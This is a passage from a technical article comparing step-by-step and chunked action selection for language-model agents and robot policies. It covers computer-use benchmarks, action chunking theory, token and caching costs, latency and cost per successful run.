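| Frozen Lake | 12 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 | 20 |

In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, success rose with the number of actions per call, up to six. In Frozen Lake, it stopped rising at three, perhaps because a slip soon makes the remaining actions in a call useless, or because the model had not been trained on that game. But games ended after five calls, so a model choosing one action per call could make only five moves. That limit partly explains the low scores on the left, and the results don't show how a model choosing one action per call would have done with unlimited calls.

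A program can also replan in response to events instead of at fixed intervals. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares having a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) check a robot every five steps with calling the model only when a measure of progress indicates trouble. With one robot controller, the second method reduced supervising calls from 57 per run to about one every four or five runs, and 61% of the runs in which the model stepped in ended in success. The controller still chose the robot's movements between calls.

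### Several clicks from one screenshot

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Most take a screenshot, call a model, make one click or keystroke and start again. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) investigated how many of those calls are necessary.

OSWorld-Human gives a short sequence of actions for each of 369 tasks and groups the actions that a user could carry out correctly from the same screenshot. Clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter can form one group, because the user doesn't need to see anything new in between. The averages for five applications show how much the grouping depends on the software.

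| Application | Single actions | Groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 57% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 7.8 | 4.0 | 49% |
| VLC (video player) | 5.1 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Chrome (web browser) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 26% |

A spreadsheet stays on the screen while the user fills in cells, so an agent can choose many actions from one screenshot. In a browser, a click often opens a new page or window, and the agent can't know where the next button will be until it appears. These groups of actions come from people who knew the right actions. The groups show how far grouping could go, but an agent that grouped its own actions might include one that depends on something it hasn't seen.

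The potential time saving is large. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that takes a person less than 30 seconds. In the two agents they timed, calls for planning and for checking or choosing actions took up most of the run, and the clicks took almost none of it. Newer and smaller systems have the same imbalance. In *PastForward* (2026), model calls take 77% of each step's time on a recent phone.

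Slow calls also weaken the main advantage of single steps. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents base an action on what was on the screen before the model began reasoning, and don't update the decision if the screen changes while it reasons. If a call takes 20 seconds, even an agent that checks the screen before every click is acting on information that is 20 seconds old.

Checking the result of each action also doesn't help if the agent can't act on what it sees. In one of Abhyankar and colleagues' runs, an agent had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planning model chose the correct click, but a second model, which turned instructions into screen coordinates, placed it near the browser tabs. After each attempt, the planning model detected that the same search engines were still showing, then issued the same click again. This went on for 18 steps and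 27 minutes.

### Why robots act in chunks

Robotics provides the best evidence against deciding one action at a time. A robot's policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action, is often a neural network trained to imitate human demonstrations. Almost all large projects that train such policies now use action chunking. The policy predicts perhaps 20 actions at once, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives a new observation. At 20 actions per second, carrying out ten takes half a second.

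*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from action chunking, which means deciding several actions at once without looking again between them. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, chunked policies succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for policies that decided one action at a time. On the ten longer tasks of Libero-10, the figures were 88.7% and 19.8%.

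One common explanation for why chunks help is that they reduce the number of decisions. Error bounds for imitation learning grow with that number, so a policy that decides only every ten actions has fewer chances to drift from the demonstrations. Another is that chunks make motion smoother. A policy that decides at every step might start to go around a cup on the left, then switch to the right and hit it, while a chunk commits the robot to one side.

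Lazzati and colleagues tested both explanations with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It therefore makes as many decisions as a single-step policy, and nothing forces successive actions to fit together. If the gains came from fewer decisions or smoother motion, the delayed policy should not have shown them. The last column shows a version that picks a random delay for each action. All figures are success rates in percent.

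| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, the delayed policy did about as well as chunking or better, so neither common explanation can account for most of the gain there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons an older observation can be better than a fresh one.

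When the demonstrators opened a drawer, they paused for several steps after reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so the current observation alone doesn't determine whether the policy should wait or pull. An observation from before the pause shows when the hand arrived.

The other reason is that an earlier observation usually contains less accumulated error. The robot has had less time to drift, so the scene is closer to those in the demonstrations. For smooth motion without randomness, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the loss of a single-step policy can grow in proportion to 2^H · ε, where H is the number of steps and ε the policy's error in the demonstrated situations. With a chunk of k actions, the bound is proportional to

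(k + 1)^(H/k) · ε

For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the first factor is about 10³⁰ and the second about 3 × 10¹⁰. Both are worst cases and far too large to predict what a real robot will do. The result is still useful because it shows that a delay of k steps gives the same bound as a chunk of k actions, even though the delay doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

A fixed delay was not enough for the harder Robomimic tasks, such as hanging up a tool. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to what they call implicit ensembling. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, so it behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel out. Random delays, which draw on the whole group, recovered most of the difference. Tests with a real robot arm on three tasks showed the same pattern.

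Smoothness does matter at higher speeds. When the robot needed 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, but treating each group of five actions as one improved results considerably. A person probably changes course only a few times per second, so neighboring actions at that speed belong to the same decision.

Other recent theory focuses on stability. A system is stable if a small disturbance shrinks by itself, as when a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if the disturbance grows, as with a pencil balanced on its tip. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that a learned policy can create instability by reacting to its own errors, and that chunks limit this by making the policy react less often.

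In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action at each state in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal then measured whether the error grew or shrank, both when the robot finished the chunk and when it made a new decision after the error. Clearly stable states were rare. Where the result was clear, errors often grew, and a new decision seldom made them clearly shrink instead. So the success of chunking can't be explained by errors shrinking on their own, and a new decision doesn't help much if the policy never learned to correct errors.

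These results apply only partly to language models. The robot policies had learned from about 50 demonstrations per task and acted without reasoning, while a language model can often work out what to do in a situation it hasn't seen before. The closest parallel in language models is self-conditioning, since in both cases the newest input is also the one most affected by earlier errors.

Deciding several actions at once makes an agent slower to react. If someone moves a bowl just after the robot has started a half-second chunk, the arm continues toward the old position until the chunk ends. That delay is short, but a language-model agent may commit to several minutes of work.

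### A program as the largest chunk

A model can also decide a very large number of steps at once by writing a program. These five lines solve Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks:

```
def solve(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "to peg", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

With n = 20, the program prints all 1,048,575 moves. The model has to get five lines right, and the computer then executes them exactly, so the chance of success no longer falls with the number of moves. If the model confuses two pegs, the program is wrong every time it runs, so a test with three disks would easily reveal the mistake.

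Programs like this can replace both whole-task and single-step calls when the rules are exact and the program can read everything it needs. Stein and colleagues' planning tasks met both conditions. A conventional planning program solved all 260, in an average of 0.1 seconds each, while their best language-model method solved 194.

Computer-use agents can take the same shortcut for part of a task. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes CoAct-1, which assigns each subtask either to an agent that clicks or to one that writes code. A short script can rename 200 files, which would take hundreds of clicks. CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps per task, compared with about 15 for two agents that only clicked. Another system in the survey, ActionEngine, turns frequent sequences of clicks into reusable programs and cut the time per task from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds.

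A program can include instructions for problems that might come up while it runs. In the storeroom example, it could include an instruction to fetch the key if the door is locked, and no second call would be needed. But the program can't handle a problem that the model didn't write an instruction for, such as a cupboard blocking the door.

Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, tested how much it helps to rewrite a robot's control program during a task. They had GPT-5.5 write Python code that controlled a simulated robot arm for up to 500 steps. The code received the positions of the arm and the objects at every step and could adjust to those positions, but its logic stayed fixed between model calls. The model either wrote one program for the whole run or looked at new images every 50 steps and rewrote the program.

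The robot completed 2 of 57 tasks (3.5%) with a single program and 20 (35.1%) when the model could rewrite the program, mainly because the model could try again after a failed grasp. In a slightly larger set of runs with rewriting, 55 included at least one failed grasp, and the robot later lifted the object in 15 of them.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Each task ran only once, and the prompt's examples each covered a single phase of a task, such as closing the gripper, which may have put the single-program version at a disadvantage. Naouali and colleagues also didn't try other intervals, so 50 steps may be too many or too few. They didn't call the model at every step because a typical call took 18.8 seconds. Ten calls took about three minutes, and 500 would have taken more than two and a half hours.

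Some steps need judgment that nobody can write down as a rule. Suppose a company wants to sort 1,000 customer emails into complaints and questions. A program can open each email and move it to a folder, but it can't reliably classify one that says "I'm still waiting, though there's no hurry." The program can again use step-by-step generation, with one model call to classify each email, and do everything else itself.

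### What favors short or long chunks

A rough calculation shows how three of the relevant conditions work together. Suppose each call takes L seconds and decides m actions. Each action has a probability q of a surprise that makes the rest of the chunk useless, and each useless action costs w seconds, including the time to undo it. If surprises are rare, about (m − 1)/2 actions are still left in the chunk when one occurs, so the extra time per action is roughly

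L/m + q · w · (m − 1)/2

The first term is the delay of the call, shared among the actions it decides. The second is the time wasted after surprises. The total is lowest when

m = √(2L / (q · w))

| Delay per call | Chance of surprise per action | Cost of a useless action | Best chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2% | 10 seconds | 14 actions |
| 2 seconds | 2% | 10 seconds | 4 or 5 actions |
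| 20 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds | 6 actions |
| 20 seconds | 2% | 100 seconds | 4 or 5 actions |

In the first row, single-step calls would add 20 seconds per action, while chunks of 10 to 20 actions would add just under 3 seconds. Avoiding very small or very large chunks therefore matters much more than choosing the exact size. Because of the square root, a model four times as fast only halves the best chunk size.

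The chance of surprise can change within a task, so a fixed number of actions per call is rarely ideal. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a robot can commit to more actions at a time while its arm moves through empty space, and should observe again sooner when it touches something, when something moves unexpectedly or when it is uncertain. The delay from a call can also vary. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether a new plan is worth requesting, then limits the prompt's length and sets a deadline for the call.

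If an action can't be undone, w has no sensible upper limit, so under the formula the agent should look immediately before that action. An agent that buys a plane ticket could fill in the passenger's name, address and date of birth in one chunk, because any mistake is easy to correct. It should then take a new screenshot, check the date and the price, and press the payment button in a separate call.

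The formula also assumes that a look always reveals any surprise and that the model can respond correctly. If a page shows "Saved" before the data has reached the server, looking after every click adds delay without revealing a failed save. In that case, better feedback, such as reading the record back from the database, may help more than shorter chunks.

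## What it costs in tokens, money and time

An agent that looks again before every action needs a new model call each time, and each call must include the instructions again. The cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes, and on whether the provider has recently processed the same text.

### Counting the tokens

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a task has s steps, the instructions take P tokens, a description of the state takes S tokens, and the answer for one step takes o tokens.

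| Method | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole-task call | P + S |
| State-only calls | s(P + S) |
| Full-history calls | s(P + S) + o · s(s − 1)/2 |

The last term is there because call 2 reads one earlier answer, call 3 reads two, and call s reads s − 1. If the history also includes tool results, such as error messages or screenshots, their length adds to o in this term. All three methods generate roughly s · o tokens, plus any reasoning.

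A 100-step task might have 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens of state and 50 tokens per answer. Doing the whole task in one call uses 1,100 input tokens. Making one call per step uses 110,000 input tokens if each call includes only the instructions and current state, or 357,500 if each call also includes all earlier answers. All three methods produce 5,000 output tokens.

State-only input grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the history grows with the square of the number of steps. In a 45-step run, the history takes as many tokens as all the repeated instructions and states together. In a 1,000-step run, full-history calls would use about 26 million input tokens and state-only calls 1.1 million. Deciding more steps per call reduces the repetition. In the 100-step example, deciding ten steps per state-only call would cut the input from 110,000 tokens to 11,000.

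### Prompt caching and current prices

The model has already processed most of this input. For every token in a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called key-value states, which it reuses when processing later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider saves these results for the opening of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model starts from the saved results and processes only what follows.

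According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Saving a million tokens in the cache for five minutes costs $10, and reading them back costs $0.20, a fortieth of the normal input price. Each read restarts the five-minute period. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached reads cost $0.40 and the cache lasts at least 30 minutes.

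At the Fable 5.2 prices, the 100-step example costs the following.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task call | 1,100 | 5,000 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| State-only calls | 110,000 | 5,000 | $1.08 | $0.31 |
| Full-history calls | 357,500 | 5,000 | $3.06 | $0.41 |

With state-only calls and caching, writing the instructions to the cache costs one cent, and reading them 99 times costs two. The 100 states all differ, so they are charged at full price, eight cents in total. The output costs 20 cents under every method. Caching therefore reduces the price of state-only calls from about five times that of a whole-task call to one and a half times.

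The full-history figure assumes that the prompt contains the instructions first, then the history, then the current state. The order matters because a change anywhere in the prompt makes the cached results unusable from that point on. If the prompt began with a move count, such as "400 moves completed", the first line would change with every call and the cache would never help. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* therefore recommends putting fixed text first and adding new text at the end.

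A badly placed cache can raise the price. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the developer marks where the saved opening of the prompt ends. If the mark comes after the current state instead of before it, every call saves a prompt that no later call will match. The state-only run would then cost $1.30, compared with $1.08 without caching.

Very short openings don't qualify. Fable 5.2 requires at least 512 tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires 1,024, so the 1,000 tokens of instructions in the example are slightly too short. OpenAI gives a formula for when it is worth making them longer. If M is the minimum length, N the number of calls, and w and r the prices of saving and reading as multiples of the normal input price, the extra text saves money when the original length exceeds

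M · (r + (w − r)/N)

With M = 1,024, N = 100, w = 1.25 and r = 0.05, this is about 63 tokens. In the example, adding 24 tokens of useful instructions would cut the cost of reading the instructions from $0.80 to about $0.05.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the savings from caching in more than 500 sessions in which agents with 10,000-token instructions searched the web to answer research questions. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80% across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cached reads on some leading models have become cheaper since those tests, which date from the beginning of 2026. In September, Anthropic cut the price of cached reads by 75% with the release of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Free Press Journal put the resulting saving at about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for heavy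 use of agents. If the price cut accounts for the whole 45%, cached reads had made up 60% of those heavy users' bills.

Even with caching, the cost of full-history calls grows quadratically with the number of steps. In a 1,000-step version of the example, full-history calls would cost $8.49 with caching and state-only calls would cost $3.01, a much wider gap than at 100 steps.

### What reasoning does to the comparison

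Providers generally charge for reasoning as output, even if they don't show it. Google, for example, lists its output prices as "including thinking tokens". If every call in the example produces 500 tokens of reasoning, the single-step methods produce 55,000 tokens in total and the whole-task call produces 5,500. But a model deciding 100 steps in one response may need to reason about each step, so the table also includes a whole-task call with 500 tokens of reasoning per step.

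| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task call, 500 tokens of reasoning in total | 1,100 | 5,500 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| Whole-task call, 500 per step | 1,100 | 55,000 | $2.21 | $2.21 |
| State-only calls | 110,000 | 55,000 | $3.08 | $2.31 |
| Full-history calls, old reasoning removed | 357,500 | 55,000 | $5.06 | $2.41 |
| Full-history calls, old reasoning kept | 2,832,500 | 55,000 | $24.86 | $3.39 |

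With caching and the same amount of reasoning per step, state-only calls cost only about 5% more than a whole-task call. Nearly all the money goes on reasoning. If single-step calls are expensive, the model may therefore be reasoning more than a simple step needs, in which case lowering the reasoning effort would save more than merging calls.

The last row matters because keeping old reasoning is now the default on many models. Anthropic keeps it in the conversation on its recent models and counts it as input in every later call. On most of those models, a long prompt costs the same per token as a short one, but Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. A full-history loop that kept its reasoning would pass that threshold after about 180 steps.

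### Why many calls take longer

A model reads a prompt quickly because it can process all the tokens in parallel, but it has to write its response one token at a time. Each call also has a fixed delay while the request travels to the provider and waits for a free machine. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Vercel, which routes requests to model providers, lists a latency of 3.4 seconds and a speed of 47 tokens per second. If every call has that delay, writing the 5,000 tokens in the example takes just under 2 minutes in one call and about 7.5 minutes in 100 single-step calls. With 500 tokens of reasoning per step under both methods, the times rise to about 20 and 25 minutes.

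Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which doubles the price and generates output up to 2.5 times as fast. It helps most when calls produce a lot of output. In the 7.5-minute run, generating output takes less than 2 minutes, so running 2.5 times as fast would save only about a minute.

Shorter contexts partly offset the disadvantage of making many calls. A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in its context, so each token takes more computation as the context grows. In the whole-task call with 55,000 tokens of output, the average new token has about 28,600 tokens before it, compared with about 1,400 in state-only calls. The calculation above assumes the same writing speed for both, so it somewhat overstates the disadvantage of short calls. The size of the overstatement depends on the model, since other parts of the computation don't grow with the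 context and many models use forms of attention that need less computation.

The calls for successive steps can't run in parallel if each prompt needs the state from the previous response. Even at one second per call, a loop of 1,048,575 calls for the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 12 days, and more computers wouldn't shorten it. Votes on a single step can run in parallel, so voting three times triples the price but adds little delay. The program does have to wait for the slowest vote, and if 5% of calls are unusually slow, about 14% of steps with three votes will include a slow one.

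Independent steps, such as sorting 1,000 customer emails, can all run at once. They also qualify for discounts on delayed responses, which are nearly useless when each call needs the previous call's result. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer allows up to two hours for a response. At two hours per call, a hundred dependent calls would take more than eight days.

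### Saving calls by planning ahead

Several systems from 2023 were designed to avoid these repeated calls. Their papers mostly compare them with ReAct, whose prompts grow with every thought, action and result.

ReWOO (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) has the model write the whole plan before any results are available, with placeholders for those results. To find out where a novel's author was born, the plan might assign the result of a first search to #E1 and then search for the birthplace of #E1. A program runs the searches and fills in the placeholders, and a final model call uses the plan and results to write the answer. On questions that require several searches, ReWOO used about a fifth as many tokens as ReAct and was slightly more accurate. Like any open-loop plan, it can't adjust to a bad result, so if the first search finds the wrong person, the second looks up the wrong birthplace.

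LLMCompiler (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) also marks which actions depend on which, so the program can run independent ones at the same time. To compare the populations of two cities, for example, it can look up both at once. It ran up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct and cost up to 6.7 times less.

Tree-Planner (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2023) plans simulated household tasks in advance but still uses some feedback. It samples several complete plans with one prompt and merges them into a tree, in which plans that begin the same way share a branch. The agent then follows the tree and calls the model where the plans diverge, with the latest observation in the prompt. Tree-Planner used 92% fewer tokens than the best earlier method, partly because the long planning instructions appear only once.

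These savings may be smaller today, because much of what these systems saved was repeated input, which caching now makes cheaper. In the 100-step example without reasoning, input makes up 93% of the cost of full-history calls without caching, but only about half with caching at current prices. The time savings hold up better, because skipping a call avoids its entire delay.

### Cost per successful run

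A cheap attempt can still be a poor bargain if it usually fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore divides the average cost of an attempt, C, by its success rate, R:

cost per success = C / R

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. A method that never succeeds has infinite cost by this measure. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the same measure to agents and computes C as in the examples above, multiplying input and output tokens by their prices. The formula assumes that a failed run starts again from scratch and that someone can tell whether a run has failed.

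The table shows one case where single-step calls are cheaper by this measure and one where they are more expensive. Both use the example's token counts without reasoning, with caching for the state-only calls. The first task has 100 steps, each right 97% of the time in a whole-task call and 99.5% of the time in a separate call. The second has ten steps and uses the accuracies Cohen and Cohen measured, 97.5% inside a complete log and 91.0% in separate calls.

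| Case | Method | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Whole-task call | $0.21 | 4.8% | $4.39 |
| 100 steps | State-only calls | $0.31 | 60.6% | $0.51 |
| 10 steps | Whole-task call | $0.029 | 77.6% | $0.037 |
| 10 steps | State-only calls | $0.040 | 38.9% | $0.102 |

In the 100-step case, an attempt with state-only calls costs 1.48 times as much as a whole-task call, so it has to succeed more than 1.48 times as often to be cheaper per success. Over 100 steps, raising per-step accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points is enough. But if whole-task calls already succeed more than 67% of the time, state-only calls can't be cheaper per success, even if they always succeed.

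The same calculation changes the ranking of the methods that Pushkin and Abbé tested. With thirteen checkers of each color, o4-mini used about 0.46 million tokens per attempt at Checkers Jumping with state-only calls, 1.5 million with voting and 7.0 million with LEAD, their lookahead method, or roughly 2,400, 7,700 and 36,000 tokens per move. Dividing tokens per attempt by the success rate gives the following figures, in millions of tokens per success.

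| Model | Checkers of each color | State-only calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 12 | no success | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 13 | no success | no success | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | no success | no success | 54.4 |

With eleven checkers of each color, LEAD has the highest success rate for o4-mini and also the highest cost per success. Voting triples the tokens but is still cheaper per success than plain state-only calls. For GPT-5.2 with fourteen checkers of each color, plain calls and voting cost about the same, so a user who can check the result might as well repeat the plain loop until it works. LEAD is worth its cost mainly where the other methods never succeed. The last row is high because Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 samples for each step instead of 17. Some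 of these figures are rough. For instance, the 12.9 is based on two successes in 50 runs.

Comparisons that report only success rates don't show that the methods used very different amounts of computation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation with matched budgets among the field's central open problems.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and the model faces 100 tasks, half of which it solves 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. The first round of attempts costs $100 and solves about 50 tasks, at $2 each. The second round costs $50 and solves about 9, at $5.56 each, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. In the third round, each solution costs about $9. *The Retry Tax* (2026) analyzes this change in the mix of unsolved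 tasks and distinguishes the average cost of all the solutions so far from the cost of the next one, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to allow another retry.

Bad attempts also often cost more than good ones. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Including failures, the average cost is about $23 per success. Running two attempts in parallel and canceling both at the first proof lowers it to about $10, because at least one of them usually finishes quickly. Stopping every attempt at $1 and starting again would lower it to $1.25, but only because a slow attempt in this example is not evidence that the problem is hard. A loop of single-step calls can often use better signs of trouble than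 the amount spent, such as a repeated arrangement.

Restarting from scratch is also the worst case for step-by-step generation. With a reliable check on each step, only failed steps need to be repeated, so the cost per success falls from C / p^s to about C / p. In the 100-step example at 97% accuracy per step, it falls from $6.52 to $0.32, plus the cost of the checks.
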